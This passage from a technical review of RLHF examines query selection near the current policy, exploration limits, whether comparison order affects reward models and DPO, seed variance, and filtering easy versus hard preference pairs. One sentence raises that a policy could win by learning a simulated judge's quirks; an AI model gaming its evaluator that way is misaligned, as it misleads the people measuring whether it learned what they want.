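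Asking about the latest policy also creates something like a curriculum. Comparisons tend to go from easy to hard without developers having to sort them, because the differences between replies become harder to judge as the replies improve. The final reward model, which had trained on all the data, predicted 74% of held-out choices correctly on early comparisons, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from later policies.

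### Questions about old behaviour

Choosing informative queries can conflict with asking about what the current policy does. Carefully chosen queries often barely outperform random ones. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the fact that a query can teach the reward model a lot about behaviour that is no longer relevant to the policy.

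A navigation task illustrates this. An agent has to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. A simulated judge compares five-step clips and prefers the one that stays closer to the goal. The agent trains with PEBBLE, and the judge answers only eight queries, one at a time. The first query is random. For later queries, the program picks clips at random from all stored experience, by disagreement among reward models, or from recent behaviour.

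Hu and colleagues mapped the third, fourth and fifth queries against the places the agent was visiting at the time. Random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked clips from places outside the agent's current range. Reward models disagree most where they have little data, including in places the agent no longer visits. An answer about such a place can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent choose its next move. The agent that got answers about its recent behaviour learned much faster.

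An example with eight queries proves little, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in three simulated running and walking tasks. They calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the behaviour in each query. This likelihood was low when PEBBLE selected queries in its usual way, and it rose substantially when the researchers restricted queries to recent behaviour. That change alone also made the robots perform much better.

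The restriction is easy to program. PEBBLE normally picks from a store of 100 trajectories, and Hu and colleagues cut this to 10 for most tasks. They chose pairs at random from the smaller store, so they needed one reward model instead of three. Their full method also takes half of the experience used to train the policy's estimates of future reward from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that inherit the label. The table gives average final scores over five runs with a simulated judge.

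| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | Full method | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The gain in two-legged walking is large, but the other gains are less certain because results varied widely between runs. In four-legged walking, the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods, well above the difference between them. The table also shows only the combined effect of all three changes.

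The most direct test of the argument changed only where the queries came from and kept the other changes in place. In one version, all queries came from recent behaviour. In two others, 20% or 50% came from the agent's whole history, in case a wider search found behaviour worth rewarding. Performance fell in both. Hu and colleagues conclude that such a search finds good behaviour only by chance and wastes answers that could have guided the current policy.

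However, an agent's history contains only what earlier policies did, and most of them were worse. The test shows that queries about past behaviour are a poor use of a small query budget, but not whether queries about promising behaviour that no policy has tried yet would also be wasteful. Using only the most recent behaviour isn't always best either, since clips from a very small store tend to be too similar for a comparison to be informative.

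The problem also depends on the training algorithm. PEBBLE has old clips available for queries because it stores past experience for reuse. Hu and colleagues point out that methods that train only on fresh behaviour, such as Christiano and colleagues' original one, avoid the problem automatically. Chatbot developers who generate new replies for each round of comparisons mostly avoid it too, but they still have to decide how often to replace the model that writes the replies.

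### Updating after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further, updating the policy after every 64 comparisons. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not with RLHF. They trained it on 200,000 different prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, served as the annotator. It converted its scores for the two answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its choice from that, so it made mistakes on close calls, as people do.

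The researchers compared four training schemes.

| Scheme | Source of the replies | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model only | Trained once | Trained once, after all comparisons are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Retrained from the start on all comparisons so far | Retrained from the starting model |
| Online | Current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Adjusted after every batch |
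| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy, with the most informative pair chosen | Adjusted after every batch, along with an ensemble | Adjusted after every batch |

The periodic scheme is close to what Bai and colleagues did, with a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons. Replacing the policy more often would improve the scheme further, but each replacement means training everything again. The online scheme avoids this by continuing from the existing parameters.

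In both the online and the uncertainty-guided schemes, the policy generates 16 candidate replies to each prompt. The online scheme picks two of them at random for the preference query. The uncertainty-guided scheme picks, from all 120 possible pairs, the one whose predicted preference has the highest variance. The variance comes from an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the main reward model's internal features. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the main model's parameter count. Each network contains a random part that stays fixed during training, which keeps the networks' predictions different where data are scarce.

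In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them settles which reading of the remark is better.

Incremental training had a serious flaw at first. The win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier saved version or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both led to a worse policy than the solution the researchers settled on, which was to add a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to the signal that trains the policy. For a reply $Y$ compared with another reply $Y'$, the signal became

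$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

A positive signal makes a reply more probable, and a negative signal makes it less probable. The program uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning, the signals without the constant are +0.3 for $Y$ and −0.3 for $Y'$, which add up to zero. Adding the constant $\epsilon$ to each signal raises the total to $2\epsilon$, a slight push towards replies that the policy already writes. Negative signals can also lower the probability of good replies that resemble the rejected ones, and the constant may prevent the collapse by offsetting this side effect.

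The researchers evaluated each policy by having the simulated judge compare it with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided scheme did best. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000, a tenfold reduction. Earlier work on active selection for language models had reported two- to fivefold reductions on a narrower range of prompts.

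Not all of that saving comes from better questions. The offline policy trained on random pairs of its own replies. The online policies also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies, and after each batch they trained on another 64 prompts without new comparisons, so they got more training out of each answer. The gap between offline and periodic training is clearer evidence for asking about what the current policy does, because the two differ mainly in where the replies come from. Likewise, the gap between the online and uncertainty-guided schemes is good evidence for active selection, because they differ mainly in which pair they select for comparison.

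The results also bear on the advice to pool all comparisons and train a new reward model on them. The two best schemes instead adjusted the same reward model throughout, using each batch of comparisons as it arrived. Any lasting damage from early comparisons was too small to cancel the advantages of these schemes. The researchers can't rule out such damage, because they did not train a new reward model on the comparisons that the best scheme had collected.

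The paper's best-known figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rates,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each scheme. Extending the curves, they predict that their best scheme with a million comparisons would match offline training with a billion. That is 5,000 times as many as they had for offline training, and at such a distance a small error in $b$ would change the result enormously.

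Even the tenfold saving depends on the simulated judge, because the same model answered the queries and decided which policy was better. A policy could win as easily by learning the judge's quirks as by learning what people want. More efficient queries could speed up both kinds of learning, and researchers would need new human judgements to distinguish them.

### Good behaviour that no query reaches

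The main objection to following the policy is that the reward model may become accurate only near the policy's current behaviour. Hu and colleagues' own theory illustrates the limit. If the learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average, each future step adds an error that counts for less the further away it is. The total is $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Allowing a further error of $\alpha$ in the policy's estimate of future reward, they get

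$$\text{error in estimated value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the first term is 100 times $\epsilon$, so accuracy matters a great deal. But the formula averages only over what the current policy does, so the bound doesn't cover the behaviour of a different, possibly better policy.

If the reward model overrates something the policy hasn't tried, the policy will drift towards it, and later queries will reveal the mistake if developers are still asking. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, some policies learned bizarre behaviour. If the reward model instead underrates something good, the policy moves away from it, so queries about the policy's behaviour may never correct the mistake.

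In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that this can last a very long time. Their example has three possible answers, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. They analyse an existing algorithm that always compares two answers from the current policy and favours answers whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain. If the baseline is the best answer and the first comparison leaves it out, the algorithm has no data on how the two bad answers compare with the best one. It therefore favours the bad answers and keeps comparing them with each other, which provides no information about the best answer.

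With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far below the optimum for up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the algorithm considers possible and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}$ is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for a $\beta$ of 0.1 and about 240 million for a $\beta$ of 0.05. An unlucky first comparison can therefore have lasting effects even without a neural network, by steering all the later questions.

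Always comparing the policy with the starting model doesn't solve the problem, because if the starting model mostly gives poor answers, the policy wins nearly every time and the reward model again learns very little from the comparisons. Li and Yan propose comparing each new policy with the one just before it, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in problems with a fixed list of possible answers. But a chatbot has far too many possible replies to list, and the proofs describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

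The basic worry does carry over to chatbots. A policy that writes the best kind of reply once in 100,000 attempts will probably not produce one in 20,000 comparisons, which contain 40,000 replies. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, point out that most online methods rely on luck to find such replies. Some add a bonus to the reward model's training, meant to favour unexplored replies. Li, Oh and Li prove that with the usual KL penalty, a common form of this bonus has no effect on the resulting policy, and that with several other penalties it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Their corrected bonus generally did better than training without a bonus. Asghari and colleagues' selection rule has a related limit, because it can choose only among the 16 replies that the policy writes.

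Developers have some practical ways to make it safer to keep queries close to the current policy. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, so they collected comparisons from several saved versions at once. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Meta's developers kept 1.5 million older comparisons in Llama 2's training data throughout the process. Hu and colleagues also kept every old answer and restricted only the new questions. Their policy-training algorithm rewards random variation in behaviour, and performance suffered when they removed that reward. This suggests that staying close to the policy is safer if the policy keeps producing new behaviour.

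## Whether the same data in a different order give a different result

If the pooling view is right, a finished set of comparisons should train much the same reward model in any order. Most experiments can't test this because they changed the comparisons along with the order. A few kept the comparisons fixed, and in most of those the order made a difference. However, the largest effects have other possible explanations or concern policies instead of reward models.

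### The same four stages in three orders

Curriculum-RLAIF trains a reward model in four stages, starting with pairs of deliberately good and bad replies and ending with pairs of unguided ones. To test whether the order matters, Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on the same stages in reverse and in a random order. For each order, the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's replies to those of the policy's starting model.

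| Starting model | Order of stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Easy first | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| | Random | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| | Hard first | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Easy first | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| | Random | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| | Hard first | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Easy first | 96% | 97% | 95% |
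| | Random | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| | Hard first | 89% | 91% | 87% |

The easy-first order beat the random order by 6 to 8 percentage points in every case. With the stages in random order, the policies averaged 87%, the same as with conventional training on unguided pairs alone. The new mixture of pairs therefore brought no gain by itself, and the method's whole advantage seems to depend on the order.

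Chance could explain one of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain nine in the same direction. Over five runs, the easy-first results had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Lin and colleagues give no spread for the other orders, but even if each of those figures came from a single run with a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference of 7 points would be about twice its standard error.

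Reversing the stages lowered the largest model's win rate by 6 to 8 points and the two smaller models' by 10 to 13. But for all three models, the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) were roughly three times as high with easy-first order as with hard-first order. The largest model's smaller drop may therefore reflect its win rates being closer to 100%, which leaves less room for differences, so it adds little to the evidence that primacy bias weakens as networks grow.

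Lin and colleagues shuffled whole stages, so the reward model still trained on one kind of pair at a time. A developer who pools comparisons would shuffle the individual pairs, so every batch would mix all four kinds. The researchers report no such run for any of the three models. Training in blocks may itself do harm, because a network can partly forget one kind of pair while it learns the next. Easy-first was the best of the three block arrangements tested, but full shuffling might do just as well.

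Easy-first order also ends on the comparisons most like the policy's own output. The policy starts out as the same model that wrote the unguided replies, so the final stage uses the kind of reply the reward model will have to score first. Hard-first order ends on pairs that include a deliberately bad reply, which a policy in training is unlikely to write. If the latest comparisons have the most influence, easy-first order should do best, hard-first order should do worst and a random order should usually fall in between, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Any of the six orders that end on unguided pairs should then do well, even one that begins with a harder stage.

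Other results in the same paper give limited evidence about why easy-first order helps. When Lin and colleagues sorted only unguided pairs, every stage contained the same kind of reply, so the last stage was no closer to the policy than the first. Sorting by the gap between the two replies' scores under the reward model being trained still raised the win rate by an average of 3 points over conventional training, and the other two measures of difficulty raised it by about 1 point. With the same three measures applied to the mixed data, the policies' win rates averaged 91% to 93%, 4 to 6 points above the random order of stages. Easy-first order thus helped more when it also put unguided pairs last, as recency would predict. But the mixed data also cover a wider range of difficulty, which could itself make sorting by difficulty more effective.

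The order of the comparisons can affect these win rates only indirectly, through a full run of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward models from the curriculum and from conventional training, but not of those from the reordered stages. The worse policies may have been trained with less accurate reward models, or with reward models that were just as accurate on human labels but guided training less well. GPT-4o's verdicts don't show which explanation is right, and they may differ from people's.

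### Other tests with fixed comparisons

In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs all from one source, which avoids the problem of ending on more familiar replies. Their system translates engineering requirements from English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about timing. One requirement is that whenever a vehicle's speed exceeds 40, its engine speed must drop below 2,500 within four time units.

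Fang and colleagues compared different orders of the training data for reward models that score translations of requirements into formulas. Reward models trained with curricula, which began with easier requirements such as those with the shortest correct formulas, led to more accurate translations. There were four reward models of eight billion parameters, and each learned to score one property of a translation, such as whether its length was close to that of the correct formula. All four used the Bradley-Terry loss and trained for five epochs.

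This result also weakens the usual explanation for why curricula work, which is that the easy pairs shown first have more reliable labels. For at least two of the four properties, a simple calculation chose the winner of each pair, so the labels were as reliable for hard pairs as for easy ones. Any benefit from easy-first order on those properties must have had another cause.

The accuracy of the final translations is again an indirect measure of the reward models. In a separate experiment, the translation system reached 61.2% on one measure of accuracy when it trained on the reward models' scores, and 60.3% when it trained on the calculated properties that the reward models are meant to imitate. A reward model that imitates those properties more closely therefore need not produce a better translator, so translation accuracy does not reliably show how close the imitation is.

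*mR3* (2025) compared several data orders for training multilingual reward models that write out a judgement instead of only giving a score. The orders included random shuffling, English first and easiest first. An example counted as easy mainly if earlier predictions for it had been consistently correct. Easiest first did best on validation data. However, when several orders are compared, the best result is usually partly due to luck, so a fair estimate of the advantage would need fresh runs and new test data.

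Agrawal and colleagues' curriculum gained only 0.3 points with a reward model for steps of mathematical reasoning. For DPO, the evidence is more consistent. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of planned and random stages with a different language model on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings. The better of their two diagonal curricula scored 36.2% on difficult questions, against 29.5% for randomly filled stages. The 6.7-point difference matches the one on their main dataset, and the standard deviations across seeds were 1 point or less.

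The control does not hold the reference model fixed. The program replaces that model whenever the policy has drifted too far from it, and the order of the data may affect how often that happens. Two runs with the same comparisons and the same rule could therefore train against different reference models. A developer deciding whether to use the method can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the order of the comparisons itself helped.

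### Replaying a policy's training data

The most carefully controlled test of order so far was done on policies. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why policies trained on their own fresh replies (online training) usually do better than policies trained on a fixed dataset (offline training). They used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

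For each dataset, a preference model with 11 billion parameters, which reads both replies at once, acted as the true judge and relabelled all the comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on these comparisons. For online training, the researchers first used the same comparisons to train a smaller preference model. The online policy then wrote pairs of replies, the smaller model picked the winners, and the policy trained on the results. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters and minimised the same loss, a relative of DPO's called IPO:

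$$\left(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is the policy's implicit reward gap. DPO's loss always falls as this gap widens, but IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly one half.

Online policies generally did better at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. One possible reason was that they had trained on a wider variety of replies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from the online run and trained a fresh copy of the starting policy on them. A standard run had 4,000 batches of 32 comparisons, or 128,000 in total. When the new policy trained on the batches in their original order, its training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of the run, and it performed about as well at the end.

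The researchers then trained a new policy on the same batches after shuffling them. The prompts, replies, labels and starting policy were unchanged, but on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness the new policy lost most of the online policy's advantage and did little better than ordinary offline training. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for the shuffled data but only one combination for the online run.

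Chat Arena was a partial exception, since the policy trained on shuffled data came much closer to the online one. The gap between the best online and offline policies was also smaller on that task than on summarization or helpfulness, so there was less of an advantage for shuffling to remove.

As Tang and colleagues shuffled the data more thoroughly, performance stayed level at first and then dropped markedly. A comparison should therefore come while the policy still writes replies similar to the ones being compared, but its exact place in the sequence doesn't matter.

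A likely explanation is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so training can lower it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the original order, both replies were probable under the policy, so an update mostly moved probability between replies it was likely to produce. In shuffled order, many early updates use replies from a much later policy, and many late updates use replies that the policy no longer produces. Making these replies less probable can move probability to replies that nobody has compared.

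Tang and colleagues considered another explanation, that shuffling moves some of the poor early replies to the end of training. To test this, they generated a new dataset using only the final online policy, so that all the replies were good. A policy trained offline on this dataset improved only slightly, so the quality of the replies was evidently not the main problem.

The effect also depended on the loss and the size of the policy. When the researchers trained policies to imitate the winning reply in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. With the original loss, the difference between online training and shuffled replay shrank on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

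None of this shows that order affects an explicit reward model, because the preference model that labelled the replies stayed fixed. A reward model's scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, as a policy's probabilities do, so lowering one reply's score need not raise another's. Even the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward doesn't follow the quality of its replies. The online policies wrote better replies, but when Tang and colleagues used the policies to judge the original comparisons, the online policies were right slightly less than half the time and the offline policies 60% to 70% of the time.

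### How much two random shuffles differ

The more results vary between random shuffles, the larger the gain needed to show that a planned order helps. In most experiments, one number, the seed, determines both the shuffle and the random starting weights of any new layer, such as the one that produces a reward model's score.

This spread has been a known problem since early work on fine-tuning language models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a study of BERT, a 2018 model, in which results varied substantially between seeds, and both starting weights and data order contributed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured the variation over five seeds on standard language tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). No seed was consistently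 better than the others across tasks.

More recent experiments separate the two sources of randomness. For *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained groups of five language models with 300 million parameters each. The table gives the standard deviation of the final loss.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
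| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources added up, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per group allow only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread. Small disturbances grow during training, so it may not matter much where they come from. Tang and colleagues similarly found, while setting up their replay, that missing one or two batches made its learning curve diverge drastically from the original.

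A data order that works well with one set of starting weights may not work well with others. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders during pretraining, then fine-tuned all 100 models in the same way. The score of an original pairing barely correlated with how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02) or how well its starting weights did with other orders (−0.12). Each combination was pretrained only once, so some of this unpredictability may be noise. Still, a developer who finds a good order for one model has little reason to expect it to work for another.

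A separate experiment in the same paper combined each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds. The choice of pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in the results, so all the randomness of fine-tuning accounted for at most 10%. Reward models also keep traits of their base models even after training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A developer worried about chance effects in training may gain more from trying another base model than from reshuffling the data.

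The variation after pretraining can still be large enough to mislead. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, which changed the order of the data and some starting weights. The results varied about twice as much as a benchmark's usual error bars would suggest, because those cover only the choice of test questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that seeds also affect the political views that models express after training on the same texts. Over three seeds, the typical standard deviation of a score for agreement with the Democratic Party ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method.

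*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured how much reward models trained on the same data differ. The researchers trained ten models independently, each time training only the final layer on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter language model. The ten scores for the same reply had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The researchers found that constant shifts in a model's scores, which change no predictions, could not explain all of the variation.

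Each of these reward models was linear, with 2,048 trainable weights on top of fixed features, so with enough regularization and training all ten should have reached the same weights. Their disagreement shows that even linear reward models can fail to do this in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from data order.

By this measure, the differences that Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues found are larger than shuffling alone would typically produce. The 0.3-point gain that Agrawal and colleagues found is small enough that a different seed alone could plausibly have produced it.

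### A decisive test on a reward model

A decisive experiment would train an explicit reward model on the same comparisons in easy-first, hard-first and stage-shuffled orders, and in many random shuffles of the individual pairs. It would repeat every planned order with several sets of starting weights, because a shuffle can work well with one set and not another.

The starting weights and the shuffle need separate seeds. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that its seed never reached the code that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group went through the examples in the same order, so the reported spread did not include the effect of order.

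The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference the experiment should detect. If the difference between two orders is as large as the standard deviation between runs, about 16 runs of each order give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference is half that size, about 63 runs of each are needed. Three or five seeds per order are enough to detect only large differences.

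An order could help because of the comparisons it puts first or the ones it puts last. To tell which, the experimenter could put the same random quarter of the comparisons last in every run, in the same order. Only the first three quarters would vary, running from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random. If easy-first order still gave the best result, recency would be a much weaker explanation. A second set of runs could put the shared quarter first and vary the order of the rest. The learning rate should stay constant, because a falling one gives earlier comparisons more weight.

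To test whether early comparisons do lasting harm, an experimenter could train reward models on the same data, placing the pairs in which a longer but worse reply won at the start, at the end or evenly throughout. The models would then score new pairs in which the longer reply is worse. Any differences between the models should shrink with further passes over the data if the pooling view is right, but some should remain if early comparisons have lasting effects.

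An experiment should mainly measure the reward model's accuracy on new human comparisons, including those between replies of similar quality and those between replies from a later policy. It could then test policies, training several with each reward model because reinforcement learning adds its own randomness.

Tang and colleagues' replay could also work for reward models. Asghari and colleagues updated theirs after every batch of new comparisons, so a researcher with their data could train fresh reward models on the same comparisons in the original order and in shuffled order. Fang and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter reward models on eight consumer graphics cards, so a university laboratory should be able to afford dozens of repeats with a smaller model.

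## Whether the gains come from timing or from which comparisons are used

A curriculum can improve a model even if the order of the comparisons has no effect. Suppose a developer sorts the comparisons from easy to hard, tests the model throughout training and keeps the best version. If that version comes from halfway through, sorting has excluded the hard half from its training data. Active selection also makes it hard to separate timing from the choice of data, because the rule that chooses each question determines both which comparisons the dataset contains and when the model trains on them.

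To separate the effects of timing and selection, an experimenter can shuffle the comparisons that a curriculum or an active-learning rule favoured and train a fresh model on them. If the fresh model does just as well, the gain came from the choice of comparisons.

### Sorting as a filter

Gao, Li and colleagues ran this test on DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a copy of the model on each half and recorded its loss on every comparison in the other half. They averaged this validation loss over three random splits. Then they trained four language models with seven to nine billion parameters in three ways: on all the comparisons in random order, on all of them from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order.

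Training on easy comparisons beat ordinary DPO by about the same amount whether the comparisons were sorted or shuffled. Performance fell when the sorted runs reached the hard comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out hard comparisons, not from the order of the easy ones.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* when they sorted prompts instead of comparisons. In self-play, a language model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and the language model trains on that pair. The researchers counted a prompt as hard if the model's replies to it had a low average score. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. One eight-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected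 win rate of 34.4% after training in random order and 33.8% after training from easy to hard. Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised the win rate to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%.

These differences are small. When the researchers trained the same model on three random samples of easier prompts, its win rate varied by 2.7 points. But removing hard prompts also helped a second model.

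One experiment did find a benefit from order itself. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted comparisons by the difference between the two replies' quality ratings and trained with DPO on all of them. Starting with the easy pairs, whose ratings differed most, worked better than random order, even though the model trained on the hard pairs at the end. The disagreement may come from the measure of difficulty, since a pair with similar ratings isn't always hard for a model to learn.

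### Why hard comparisons might do harm

Gao and colleagues argue that some comparisons are beyond a model's ability. They first considered whether the hard comparisons were mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, but this is a weak test, because reversing a whole group helps only if most of its labels are wrong. In a better test, they reversed only the labels that differed from a strong reward model's, which raised win rates by less than one point after correcting for length. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random comparisons into every batch of the sorted data prevented the drop in performance.

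Larger models also did best with a larger share of the data. In tests on one family of models, the three-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 64% of comparisons, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of training on hard prompts depends on a model's ability, not its size. They trained models on the hardest quarter of prompts or on an equal number of easier ones. For the eight-billion-parameter model above, the length-corrected win rate was 24.2% with hard prompts and 29.5% with easier ones. For a more capable model of the same size, the rates were 34.3% and 34.8%. The weaker model did not clearly improve when it was given better winning replies to imitate on hard prompts, including replies from a 70-billion-parameter model.

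Filtering out hard comparisons doesn't always work, though. Gao and colleagues' filter raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for one model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for another, but they acknowledge that it favours longer replies. When Pang and colleagues tried the same method with a different judge, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, while the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Much of the improvement in that test probably came from longer replies.

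### Whether easy or hard pairs teach more

All of these difficulty measures are imperfect, so a pair may look hard only because the measure is wrong. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming an oracle reward model whose scores count as the truth. They compared pairs with large and small true reward gaps for training reward models, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt.

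Easier pairs consistently gave better results, most clearly with small base models, and the advantage remained when noise was added to the reward estimates. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth as much training. This is the most direct evidence that easy pairs are valuable regardless of when they appear in the sequence.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, by Lin et al., a different group from the one behind Curriculum-RLAIF, uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how much the loss on a sample of comparisons tends to differ from its expected value. This difference is smaller when reward gaps are large and consistent. Labels on such pairs are nearly always the same, so a limited sample represents them well. Filtering for large gaps also made reward models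 more accurate in experiments with three open models.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They trained reward models on the 10% of comparisons with the smallest implicit reward gaps, on a random 10%, and on the full dataset. The table shows the accuracy of these two-billion-parameter models on a standard benchmark.

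| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hardest pairs beat random ones on every dataset. They also did so with DPO, by about one percentage point.

In DPO, validation loss falls as the implicit gap rises, so Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues ranked comparisons by the same quantity, but they kept opposite ends of the ranking. Gao and colleagues measured it with copies of the model they were about to train, while Qi and colleagues used another language model that had already been through several rounds of preference training. A pair that still has a small gap under such a model may be quite learnable for a new one.

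Qi and colleagues also report that their method beat Gao and colleagues' filter, but the comparison was unfair to the filter because they allowed every method only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues usually kept at least half and found that keeping too little also hurts.

The theoretical argument for hard pairs also does not apply at the start of DPO training, when every pair has an implicit reward gap of zero in the policy being trained and therefore the same update multiplier of 0.5. Qi and colleagues point out that the multiplier is larger for a pair with a small gap than for one with a large positive gap, but that describes the model used to measure the gaps.

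### Two kinds of close comparison

Part of the disagreement may arise because a small reward gap can mean two different things. In a toy reward model, the score is a single weight $w$ times a reply's quality, and the true weight is 1. The Fisher information measures how much an answer is expected to narrow down $w$. For two replies whose quality differs by $d$, it is

$$I(d) = d^2\, p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(d).$$

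| Quality difference $d$ | Chance that the better reply wins | Information about $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

The answer to the closest comparison is the least predictable, but it reveals almost nothing about the weight because the replies are so similar. The most informative pair is fairly easy to judge, and very easy pairs are less informative.

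When the reward depends on several features, however, two replies can have similar rewards because large differences between them cancel out. For example, one might be more accurate and the other friendlier. The labeler's choice between them then helps show how much each quality is worth, which an easy pair can't do if the better reply is both more accurate and friendlier. A filter based only on the reward gap can't distinguish these trade-offs from near-duplicates.

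Zhao and Jun provide a theoretical case for asking about close pairs. Their goal is to predict the preferred reply correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. Standard methods ask about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. But if the estimated gap is between 2 and 6, the model already knows which reply is better, so another answer is wasted. If the estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5, the model doesn't know, although the range is narrower. Their rule therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true gap. If $z$ is the difference between the replies' features, $\theta^*$ the true weights and $\lambda_z$ the share of questions spent on pair $z$, the ideal allocation is

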